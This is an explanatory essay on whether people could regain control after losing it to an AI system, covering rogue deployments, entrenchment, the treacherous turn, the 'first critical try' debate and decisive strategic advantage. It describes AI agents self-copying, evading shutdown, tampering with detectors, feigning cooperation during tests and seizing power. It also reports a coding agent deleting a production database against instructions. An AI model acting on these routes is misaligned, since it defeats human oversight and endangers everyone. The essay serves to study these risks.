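# Could humanity regain control after losing it to an AI system?

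## What does losing control of an AI system mean, and what would count as regaining it?

Researchers disagree about whether people could regain control of a highly capable AI system. Some argue that a single serious failure of oversight would be irreversible, because the system would use it to stop anyone from correcting the mistake. Others reply that AI systems need human labour, factories and electric power, and that developers build them in successive generations, so people would lose control slowly enough to take it back.

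### Agents and the people who oversee them

The dispute mostly concerns AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions on computers, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. It is built around a model, a large file of numbers (the "weights") that a company produces by training on huge amounts of text and practice tasks. An ordinary program gives the model a task, and the model writes out an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The program performs that action and feeds back the result, and the loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, usually while building the next one. Each round of training, testing and releasing a model is called a model generation.

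People oversee AI agents partly by limiting what the agents can access and do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, distinguishes an agent's access (such as an internet connection or a cloud computing account) from its permissions (authorisation to run code, spend money or open accounts). An agent that can create cloud servers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. People, or other AI models working for them, also monitor agents by reading logs of their actions and often their written reasoning. People can also shut an agent down by ending its process, cancelling its passwords or switching off the machine. Shutdown works as long as the operators know which machines to switch off and still have authority over them.

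A lapse is a failure of oversight that lets an AI system act without effective human supervision, whether or not harm follows. An engineer may grant overly broad permissions, a monitor may miss something, or the system may find a flaw in its containment. Presumably many lapses go unnoticed because the system keeps doing its work.

Lapses matter more if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and would reject. A system can be misaligned without any malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which an agent was trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same spot during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a place, and its performance in training had not revealed this. A more capable misaligned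 system might supply false information, conceal what it had done or resist shutdown, because each of these would help it keep pursuing its goal.

### Rival definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. That phrase leaves open whether control counts as lost when recovery is possible but ruinous. The newer definition includes such cases, so it is consistent to think that people might lose control of AI and that they could regain it with terrible losses.

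Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, came at the problem through scenarios. Working at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, they read 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four existing definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. From these they drew three degrees of loss of control, which differ in severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and in persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

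- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- A bounded loss of control does great damage. People can still contain it, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- A strict loss of control is as severe and as permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between a deviation and a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage. This is the inflation-adjusted threshold at which a US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event.

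The taxonomy is of limited help with recovery. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of persistence, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes. An accident that does $50 billion of damage in a day therefore scores as high for persistence as one that does the same damage over a decade. They also set aside permanent human disempowerment short of extinction as too uncertain, although that outcome is central to any argument about finality. Gruetzemacher (2026) bases the framework in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* on the split between "extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery, and points out that an impossible recovery need not mean that everyone dies. People might live on indefinitely without control over the world.

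Whether an incident counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. In 2025, for example, a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database (the live data that its service ran on) despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues conclude that the deletion fits this definition because nobody was reliably directing the agent. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still. According to *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the bill requires only that a system behave contrary to human instruction. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the deletion is not a loss of control, because regaining control was simple. On Apollo's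 scale, it would be a deviation.

Under the European or the Senate wording, humanity has already lost control of an AI system and recovered without much trouble. Under the stricter wording, no such loss has happened yet. The stricter sense is the one that matters for the dispute over whether a loss of control would be permanent, since nobody doubts that a company can survive a deleted database.

Assessments also varied after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), called the attack a warning shot, meaning a failure serious enough to alarm people but mild enough for them to survive and study. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, put this and similar incidents at Level 2 on a warning scale from 0 to 5. Arnold and Llerena (2026),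 in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, judged that US state laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack.

It also matters whose control is at stake. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. A company may lose control of an agent while a government can still cut the power to the building where it runs. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a country that stopped an AI system by blacking out its own power grid would have dealt with the AI but, for a time, lost control of nearly everything else. Gruetzemacher likewise would judge a recovery by its speed and by whether it leaves people with real options and a working government. On that view, people have regained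 control when they can again stop, correct or replace the AI systems, and when enough of their society still functions for them to decide what to do next.

### Four stages, from a lapse to a decisive advantage

Losing control of an AI system can mean anything from a deleted database to a world that people no longer steer. We can divide this range into four stages: a lapse, a rogue deployment, entrenchment and a decisive strategic advantage. Recovery means something different at each stage.

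Recovering from a lapse is ordinary computer administration. Someone ends the process, cancels the agent's credentials, restores the data from a backup and fixes whatever let the agent through. Discovering the lapse is often harder.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a rogue deployment as a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. To regain control, people must notice the agents, find every copy and cut each one off. If the agents are running on their own developer's computers, the developer can shut down all of that hardware if necessary, so most of the difficulty lies in detection. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. METR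 expected their plausible robustness to grow substantially in the following months, so the finding offers little reassurance about later systems.

A rogue deployment becomes entrenched when it can survive active attempts to find and stop it. Agents might achieve this by placing spare copies on computers that their developer does not own, or by tampering with the software meant to detect them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which an agent gains the ability to copy itself, secure computing power and evade shutdown, and its copies keep running after its original task has ended. The organisation that first deployed the agent may believe it has retired these copies, but they are spread across machines with many different owners, and no single party has the authority to switch them all off.

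Recovery from entrenchment has two parts, and Gruetzemacher is careful to keep them apart. Containment stops the AI system from operating and spreading, for example by cutting off its computers, networks or power. Neutralisation removes the threat itself, including hidden copies, so that people can safely lift the containment. If they lift it too early, they are back where they started, because a dormant copy on some forgotten device can start up again. The expense comes from the fact that people depend on the same networks and power stations as the AI does, and a long shutdown could do enormous harm of its own. Most of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* means by "extremely costly" probably belongs here. (Whether anyone has a workable plan for such a shutdown is a separate matter.)

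An AI system, or a set of them, has a decisive strategic advantage when it has enough power to disempower humanity if it tried. Regaining control would then mean taking power back from a system, or systems, able to prevent it. Gruetzemacher associates the "impossible" half of the definition with this stage, and proposes hardening physical infrastructure in advance so that no AI system can reach it. A failure at this stage would remove the means of correcting it.

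An AI system can have the power to take over before it uses that power. Offices would still open, and shutdown commands might even work, but only because the system did not resist them. People would be relying on its motives. Some researchers call the first time people have to do this the "first critical try." The argument that losing control would be permanent depends heavily on the idea that nobody can rehearse this first try.

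An AI system could also have power over people while still depending on them. A self-sufficient AI controls enough machinery to maintain and multiply itself without human labour. A system able to overthrow governments might still need technicians to replace its failed chips, so it would have reason to wait, or to keep the technicians.

The claim that failure is final is therefore about the later stages, especially the last. It does not imply that every lapse is a catastrophe, so lapses that companies have cleaned up do little to refute it. The two sides disagree about how easily the first stage leads to the last. If a capable misaligned system could go from one unsupervised afternoon to entrenchment before anyone noticed, safety depends almost entirely on preventing lapses. People will have many chances to catch the system if each step takes months, a lot of hardware and the unwitting help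 of many people.

A route to the last stage can also begin with a deliberate decision. Developers and governments could give AI systems broad permissions over important infrastructure because it is profitable or because a rival has done it. Researchers distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually stop exercising meaningful oversight. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also distinguish a quick, overt takeover from a slow accumulation of weaknesses that ends in one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think the gradual kind is more likely. A gradual loss gives people time to react, but only if they notice it, and a society that has come to depend on its AI systems may be unwilling to switch them off.

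### Where the idea comes from

People worried about losing control to machines before computers existed. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of a remote country have destroyed most of their machines, after one of their scholars argued that machines were evolving faster than any animal and would end up as the masters. The scholar also argued that people already depended on machines to survive, so the novel is an early example of the worry about gradual dependence too. As Gruetzemacher notes, the machines in *Erewhon* never take control. But Alan Turing cited the book when he remarked, in a piece published after his death, that machines might one day do so. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for people to interrupt it, and that they had better be sure of the purpose they gave it.

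I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, took the argument further in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so that each could build a better successor. Good thought people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine stayed docile enough to explain how they could control it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" and said outright that an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its goals, so they would probably get only one chance.

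## Why might a single failure be final?

Bostrom's remark that people would probably get only one chance compresses an argument with several steps, and critics object to different ones. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. A capable misaligned AI system gains by stopping people from correcting it.
2. At some level of power, it can stop them.
3. People can safely test their methods for controlling AI systems only on systems below that level.
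4. The results of those tests may not carry over to systems above it.
5. So the first real test of the methods may also be the last.

A system can gain by resisting correction even if it has no built-in drive to survive. Suppose the coin-game agent were far more capable and understood that its developers meant to retrain it. After retraining, it would no longer head for its favourite spot, so avoiding the retraining would serve its current goal. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal, provided the system makes plans and takes account of the people overseeing it. A model that cheats on coding tests, or behaves erratically in unfamiliar situations, is also misaligned, but it has no plan to keep anyone from fixing it.

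The argument assumes that an AI system becomes powerful enough to stop people, though whether any could is a large question in its own right. Given that assumption, the limit on safe testing is almost self-evident, because a trial run of a system that could take over is dangerous whatever its developers call it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that test results may not carry over, which is an empirical question about AI on which researchers differ a great deal.

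### The treacherous turn

Bostrom gave the best-known reason for distrusting the tests in *Superintelligence*. He considered a proposal to run a new AI system in a sealed-off environment, watch how it behaves, and release it only if it is cooperative. A system with good goals would cooperate, but so would a system with bad goals if it understood that cooperating would get it released. Once it was strong enough, the system with bad goals would stop pretending, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn.

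How much observers can learn from testing a system depends on what the system understands. Suppose they start out thinking it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe system always passes their test. If an unsafe system fails half the time, one pass raises the probability of safety from 1/2 to 2/3, and ten independent passes raise it above 99.9%. But if an unsafe system understands enough to pass every time, the probability stays at 1/2 however many tests the system passes.

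Bostrom also worried that the track record before such a failure would mislead people. He imagined years in which software became safer as it became smarter, with driverless cars, for example, crashing less as they improved. People would reasonably conclude that intelligence and safety go together. The trend would reverse once the systems were strong enough, and the safety record would look best just before that happened.

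Some treacherous turns would involve no deception. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI system has the goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being useful. Once it is capable enough, it finds that it can do so by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. The system hid nothing and its goal stayed the same, but it now had an option that it had lacked during testing.

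Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the problem as a "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, posted in June 2022. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people across most intellectual work.) He thought humanity would find out within a century which ideas worked if it could go back four years after each fatal failure and start again.

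Yudkowsky granted in the same passage that people could gather plenty of information from weaker systems, but elsewhere in the list he doubted its value. He argued that some problems, including deception of overseers, appear only in very capable systems. If deception appears about as early as the average problem, roughly half of the problems will first appear after systems have begun to deceive, when observers can no longer take what they see at face value. He more or less admitted that this is a guess about an unknown set of problems, so the "half" is only an illustration.

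### Two lost spacecraft and a lost war

Yudkowsky returned to the subject on 4 May 2026 in an essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything. He calls any feature of a project that makes it prone to fail a "Murphy's curse", after the law that whatever can go wrong will. He suggests the word "irretrievability" because, in his experience, people in AI safety persistently misunderstand "you only get one try". Most of the essay consists of historical cases.

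The first is Viking 1, a NASA lander that had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had expected to have to fix something after launch, so they had built the lander to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update to change how the battery discharged, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky compares the radio link to the wings of an aeroplane, which keep the plane up without making it any lighter, so it falls if they stop working.

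People who can retrain an AI system or switch it off are like the Viking engineers in that they depend on software, passwords and other people, any of which can fail. The analogy is weaker on inaccessibility, because Viking 1 was on another planet and had only one channel, whereas someone can walk into a data centre and cut the power. An AI system becomes as unreachable as the lander only if it defeats several independent means of correction, for example by copying itself to machines that nobody knows about. On the other hand, an AI system might try to prevent people from regaining control, while Viking 1 broke by accident.

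NASA launched Mars Observer in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. It went silent after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test hardware in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant physics almost exactly, but no test on Earth reproduced such a long, slow leak in zero gravity. Yudkowsky concludes that good theory, careful testing and experience with similar machines can all help a great deal and still not be enough.

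The lost mission shows that this can happen, but one case can't show how often it does. Yudkowsky himself says in passing that space probes built to such standards succeed more often than not. In the discussion under the essay, a former aerospace engineer estimated that about half of the early cubesats (very small satellites made from off-the-shelf parts) never made contact after launch or went silent within days, and that the failure rate later fell to around 20%. The engineer attributed the drop partly to serious companies launching many copies of one design, and partly to newcomers being able to buy parts that had already flown. Other people's launches had, in effect, given the newcomers some extra tries. So space engineers do learn across missions, and how much they learn depends on how much of the new machine has been used before.

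The third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building along its borders in 1929. They left a gap at the heavily forested Ardennes. French planners expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the forest, which would give France time to move up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through too fast for that, and France fell.

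Yudkowsky uses this case against people who say that AI developers will have many tries because they will encounter misbehaving systems many times. France could have withstood losing most of its many encounters with German soldiers, but not losing the war. He calls the error a fallacy of composition, and gives the example of a shoe company, which can redesign a bad shoe several times but will usually run out of money only once. By the same reasoning, an AI company that has restored a deleted database has recovered from a small failure, which does not show that it could recover from losing control of an AI system.

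He also uses the invasion to argue that gradual trouble can still be fatal. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France could not study the first and rebuild its forts before the next arrived, because forts take years to build. The danger depends on how fast the trouble develops relative to how fast people can respond. One commenter pointed out that this could favour humanity, because governments might manage to ban the training of new models during an AI disaster that unfolded slowly enough.

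Other commenters disputed the military history, saying that the Maginot Line was meant to push a German attack north into Belgium, where France could meet it with most of its army in one decisive battle. The line did this, but the French army lost the battle. The analogy still mostly holds, since France had staked everything on a plan that failed. A more important difference is that France was eventually liberated with the help of allies Germany had not conquered, while humanity as a whole has no such allies.

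A bigger difficulty with using a war as the example is that Germany also had only one try, and it won. One commenter observed that this is true of both sides in any war, and each only has to make fewer mistakes than the other, so the odds can't be inferred from having only one try. Another asked whether an AI system attempting its first takeover would face the same problem. Some said no, because a superintelligence would be playing against people as an adult plays chess against a baby, or because it could hide copies of itself and try again after a failure. The questioner answered that the first system to try would probably not be that superior, and that it would be acting in a society nobody can predict well, with no data on previous takeovers. This seems right for a system only somewhat more capable than people, and it is a good reason to think that some early attempts would fail.

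### What counts as a first critical try?

Some of the disagreement comes from the term "one-shot". One participant in the discussion asked whether any extinction threat would not be one-shot. If the term means only that failure is irreversible, it applies to every extinction threat and doesn't distinguish AI from the rest. If it means that people have had no practice, then "practice" needs a definition. Deflecting a small asteroid might count as a first try at deflecting a large one. By a similarly loose standard, humanity's first try at surviving AI came in 2019 with GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that could barely write a coherent page.

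The most useful answer in the thread was that a try is critical if it is likely to prevent further tries. An asteroid mission that misses does not stop anyone from launching another. People can keep trying until the asteroid arrives, so the number of tries they get depends on how quickly they can build rockets. Switching on a misaligned superintelligence would be a critical try because the system would stop people from trying again.

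Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who works on AI forecasting, defined "first" and "critical" separately in the same discussion. He treats "first" as a matter of degree: the more a try differs from everything before it, the more it counts as a first. Sending a rocket into orbit when nothing has yet left the atmosphere ranks high on this scale, and the eleventh flight of a space capsule ranks low if ten identical capsules have all come back safely. A try is "critical" if failure would be unacceptable. Kokotajlo thinks there will be at least one moment when an AI system could take over and conditions differ in important ways from anything people have tested. He expects several, because each generation of AI systems will help build the next, and an aligned generation could still produce a misaligned successor.

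Whether a try is critical is also a matter of degree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who ties the first critical try to the first decisive strategic advantage, notes that a takeover attempt has some probability of success. There may be a series of systems, each with better odds than the last, rather than a single day when a system becomes able to take over. A system that estimated its chances at one in five might still try, particularly if it expected its developers to replace it soon, and its attempt would probably serve as a warning shot. A more patient system would wait for better odds. The argument that a single failure would be final is strongest if AI systems are patient, or if their odds improve so quickly that few of them ever face such a gamble.

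### How much can weaker systems teach?

Within weeks, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered the 2022 list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend.) He accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims. Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the claim that they cannot learn anything about it from experiments and failures before then. He pointed out that researchers can build toy models of alignment failures. He also said they can judge their progress by standards for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) that they cannot yet meet and theoretical questions that they cannot yet answer.

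Christiano thought that researchers could study deception in advance as well. If they fail to solve it, deception will kill them, and the problems it was hiding will make no difference. If they solve it, they can go on to study those problems. He also doubted that a system could lie low for long, because developers constantly train their models to do impressive things, which selects against any model that holds back its abilities. This is a decent reply to the concern that a system could conceal how capable it is, but a weaker one if the system shows its full abilities and conceals only what it would do with more power.

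Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, had written a similar list and posted it under Christiano's. He wrote that talk of a first critical try downplays trial and error on non-critical tries. He added that systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers clumsy attempts to catch and study. Carlsmith makes much the same point about takeover attempts.

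Christiano still sees very little chance that humanity would keep meaningful control of its future if a very powerful unaligned system were running on a server farm somewhere, and he thinks a catastrophe could well look like a sudden coup. He is particularly worried about incentives. Engineers usually fix a problem because their product won't work otherwise, but companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem much harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

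Chernobyl may be an example of what he fears. According to a commenter who appears to know the Soviet nuclear industry, at least two people had described in classified reports how that type of reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. The authorities judged the technical fix too expensive for such a risk. They relied on an operating rule instead, but the control room did not display the number operators needed to follow it. If the account is accurate, the institution did not use a lesson that some people had learned before the disaster.

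Yudkowsky replies that he never denied that people can learn from weaker systems. France learned from the First World War and NASA learned from earlier probes, but his question is whether they learned enough. Another participant compares the misreading to a painter asking whether this month's sales will cover the rent and being told that selling paintings brings in money.

Yudkowsky is very pessimistic about whether people will learn enough. He says that watching how someone handles ten dollars tells you little about whether to trust them with a billion, because they can think about which sum is worth stealing. An AI system that could not win a conflict with humanity is like the person with ten dollars, and if it reasons correctly, it knows this. He challenges his opponents to argue that going from such a system to one that could kill everyone is a smaller change than going from a vacuum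 chamber to actual space, and he plainly thinks nobody could seriously argue this.

His critics had some excuse for the misreading. One reader reread the 2022 list and found that it does mention gathering information from weaker systems, but is extremely negative about the value of that information. This reader judged Christiano's paraphrase a mild exaggeration and Marks's an accurate summary, which seems fair.

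Marks restated his view in the thread. He wrote that at each level of AI capability there is some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, which is another way of saying that there will be critical tries. He thinks that probability depends substantially on what people do beforehand with less capable systems: alignment research, hardening the world against attack, and getting as much useful work out of those systems as possible. He agreed with another participant that the remaining disagreement was about how much learning carries over, since both sides accept that some does. The essay had not changed his estimate, because analogies with spacecraft cannot show how similar one AI system is to the next.

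The answer depends partly on ordinary matters, such as how long people have with the weaker systems and whether they use the time well. It also depends on what changes between systems. Kokotajlo listed several possible changes:

- Developers may alter the design and the training of a new model in many ways at once, having tested the combination only at small scale.
- The system may be able to tell whether it is in a test or really running a company's research. A crash-test dummy only has to weigh as much as a person, but a test of an AI system has to convince the system.
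- A large population of copies, working and arguing together at high speed, may come across ideas that no test exposed them to, and change their goals as a result.

Christiano expects no single drastic jump, because developers keep training their systems as the systems gradually become more capable. How much safety this provides is disputed. Small steps help only if surviving the earlier ones makes the later ones less dangerous. One commenter gave the example of someone who fears that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Setting off a bomb a tenth of the size, and then one a fifth, would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe.

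Physicists faced this question before the first atomic test and answered it by calculation. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible*, a more optimistic post, uses the episode to argue that people can know something is safe before they do it. The physicists could know this because they had a good theory of how nuclei behave. Yudkowsky thinks AI developers have no comparable theory, and likens them to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but little idea why.

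Experiments can narrow the dispute. Researchers can check whether a safety method they developed on one model still works on its successors. A long run of successes would be real evidence for Christiano and Marks's view. But that evidence would come entirely from systems that could not have taken over, and researchers would also see a long run of successes before a treacherous turn.

### From "unrecoverable" to "likely"

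The risk of permanently losing control to a particular AI system is the product of three probabilities: that the system becomes able to take over, that it tries if it is able, and that people fail to recover if it is able and tries. The irretrievability argument gives strong reason to think the third is close to one, partly because a system able to overpower humanity could also overpower people's attempts at repair. It gives almost no evidence about the other two. If the chance that a capable system tries is one in a million, the failure would still be unrecoverable, but the risk from that system would be tiny.

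Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. Each sip is a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker would not live to learn from the mistake. People drink anyway because the chance is so small. He adds that a risk may come from the limits of people's knowledge and have little to do with their skill. If ordinary training methods happen never to produce systems that scheme against their developers, then every way of proceeding would have been safe all along, but it would still have been reckless to proceed without knowing this.

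People also sometimes succeed at hard things the first time. Carlsmith mentions the Moon landing, which engineers prepared for by practising in similar conditions where less was at stake. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* points out that the first critical try need not be the first attempt at a method, just as engineers do not have to build a bridge a hundred times to know that it will stand. A commenter on the post objected that well-funded space missions still often fail, and that developers grow AI models through training rather than designing them part by part. Bridges are safe because engineers understand steel, so the example is encouraging about AI only if researchers come to understand their models nearly as well before they need to. The post says its biggest concern is that AGI will arrive first.

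To show that an unrecoverable failure is likely, the argument needs at least three more premises. Misalignment would have to be common in very capable systems, it would have to lead them to try to take power, and developers would have to go ahead before they had an alignment method that worked. On the second premise, one participant thought the whole dispute depended on how often failed alignment produces a schemer rather than a system that cheats or flails. Yudkowsky believes all three premises, and in 2022 he wrote that he would gladly accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing a billion people. Most of his reasons are in the rest of that 2022 list, and the 2026 essay relies on them more than it argues for them.

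Kokotajlo's estimates show how much these extra premises can matter. If the only difficulties were having to succeed on a single critical first try and people's usual optimism about their own projects, he would put the chance of success at about two in three. If developers had to succeed on more than one such try, the chance would fall below half. After also allowing for developers' poor understanding of their models, secrecy between companies, and above all the pressure to beat rivals, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90% if the companies keep racing as they now plan to. His overall estimate of the chance of failure is lower because governments might agree on rules that slow the race.

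He also says people could make a future try less of a first by testing systems in conditions the systems cannot tell from the real thing, or less critical by adding enough monitoring and redundancy that a misaligned system would not get far. When another participant asked about interpretability, Kokotajlo said much of his remaining hope lay there, because it could expose a failure while people were still able to fix it. Someone replied that the company would then carry on anyway, since otherwise OpenAI would catch up.

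## Could one AI system, or several together, gain enough power to win?

The argument that a single failure could be final assumes that an AI system, or a group of them, has a decisive strategic advantage when the failure happens. Without that advantage, an escaped agent is a serious problem for engineers, police and armies, but they can make mistakes in dealing with it and try again.

Whether an AI system has enough power to win depends on how well the world can defend itself. A system that could overpower today's world might fail against a world that had spent five years improving its defences. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on relations between governments, calls an advantage decisive only if the holder can also keep its position indefinitely.

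### How a leading system might pull ahead

Bostrom's argument, as Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised it for an online reading group on his book, is about the gap between the most advanced AI project and the runner-up. In some historical technology races, the gap was between a few months and a few years. The value of such a lead depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose two projects improve at the same exponential rate and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is ahead by a factor of 64, and if it doubles every week, by a factor of about 67 million. (No single number measures capability, so the figures only illustrate how much a fixed lead can come to be worth.)

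AI progress might accelerate and become very fast if AI systems took over the research that improves them. A project that began its own rapid improvement shortly after the leader could then be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence, and the leader could use its lead to stop others from catching up. *The polarity problem* suggests, as a first approximation, that one system will end up dominant if the time it takes to gain power is short compared with the delay before a second power-seeking system appears.

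Christiano disagreed in a reply that Grace published with her summary. He wrote that new technologies usually spread and that a small group with a technological lead still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. That multiple is out of date because AI companies have grown since 2014. A company spending $100 billion a year would need to become only 100 times as productive to reach the same output.

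One participant objected that an AI system would not have to outproduce the world, because it could outmatch just the world's armies, or it could steal. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company was to steal everyone else's. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could give a decisive advantage, especially if it took people by surprise. A sudden change in what is valuable could have a similar effect. If AI research capacity abruptly became the most important resource, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90%.

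Grace added that an AI program could do more useful work than all of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because its copies might work for many customers with different aims. This is a good point about obedient copies, but copies that are all misaligned in the same way may end up on the same side, whoever they work for.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is similarly sceptical. It argues that very advanced AI might give a decisive advantage over rivals who have only today's systems, but not over rivals whose systems are only slightly less advanced. The paper acknowledges that AI systems that discover better training algorithms could open up a large lead, provided each round of discoveries doesn't yield much less improvement than the one before.

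In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that a decisive lead could arise without any sudden jump. He supposed that AI would make history run 10 to 100 times as fast as it did during the Industrial Revolution. A lead of three years at 10 times the speed, or about four months at 100 times, would then be worth about thirty years of industrial progress. But several nations shared the lead during the Industrial Revolution and kept one another in check, and Kokotajlo later added a note saying that his original argument contained a big mistake. The case for one dominant system therefore still rests mostly on fast self-improvement.

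### Turning ability into power

*Superintelligence 8* (2014), the next instalment of the reading group, summarises six abilities that Bostrom said would help an AI system take control: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. He called an ability a "superpower" only if the system was much better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. A system with one superpower might use it to acquire others. For example, a system with strong skills in AI research could build social skills that it lacked. In Bostrom's scenario, the system improves itself and plans in secret before its treacherous turn.

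Speed and copying may matter as much as any single skill. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asks readers of *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) to imagine a new country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate and able to think ten times as fast as everyone else. If it chose to, he writes, this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". The obvious objection is that its inhabitants would have no bodies. Amodei answers that they could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, design robots, or act through people who had never met them. (How long they would need those people is a separate question.)

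A system might also gain leverage without coming close to conquest. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that it could break into critical systems or steal sensitive information and then use that access or information to bargain.

An AI system may gain power most easily when people give it authority. For example, a system that already runs a government's cyber-defences does not have to hack into them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence subverts the political and military authorities, perhaps through a backdoor that one engineer inserted. *Could a company overpower nations* discusses a company whose AI is so much more capable than all others that people have to rely on that AI to protect them from it. A human might be in control in both cases, but a misaligned system in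 the same position would have the same access.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, doubted that much more intelligence would necessarily bring much more power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size made humans dominant. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. His objection is strong against the idea that intelligence alone is enough, but weaker against a system that also has money, a million copies of itself and the passwords to a power grid.

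Great power alone does not make humanity's loss of control permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts that a concentration of power will permanently disempower people has to explain why the available means of correcting it would fail.

### Carlsmith's four kinds of advantage

Carlsmith divides decisive strategic advantages into four kinds, according to how many AI systems have to act and whether they act together. In a slightly expanded version of his example, Agent A escapes from a company's computers in one country, copies itself to server farms there and starts gathering money and computing power. Six months later, Agent B, from another company, does the same in another country.

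An AI agent has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI system. Its copies count as part of the same agent as long as they share its origin and work towards the same outcome, so a million copies might still be one agent. If such an agent tries to take over, humanity loses. This is the only kind of advantage for which one lapse is clearly enough, since the outcome doesn't depend on any other AI system. To prevent it, people would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system, by improving defences and spreading AI capability more widely. Carlsmith thinks this may well be possible and is worth working towards.

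A set of AI systems has a coordination advantage if its members could win by working together and are able to do so. Suppose that system A can seize computers but cannot hold them against the AI system that guards the country's networks. Humanity then loses only if the guard and any other system the plan needs join A. A's escape alone would not be enough, but it might be if a second lapse let A exchange messages with the guard. People can reduce the danger by cutting off such channels or by depending less on AI systems for protection.

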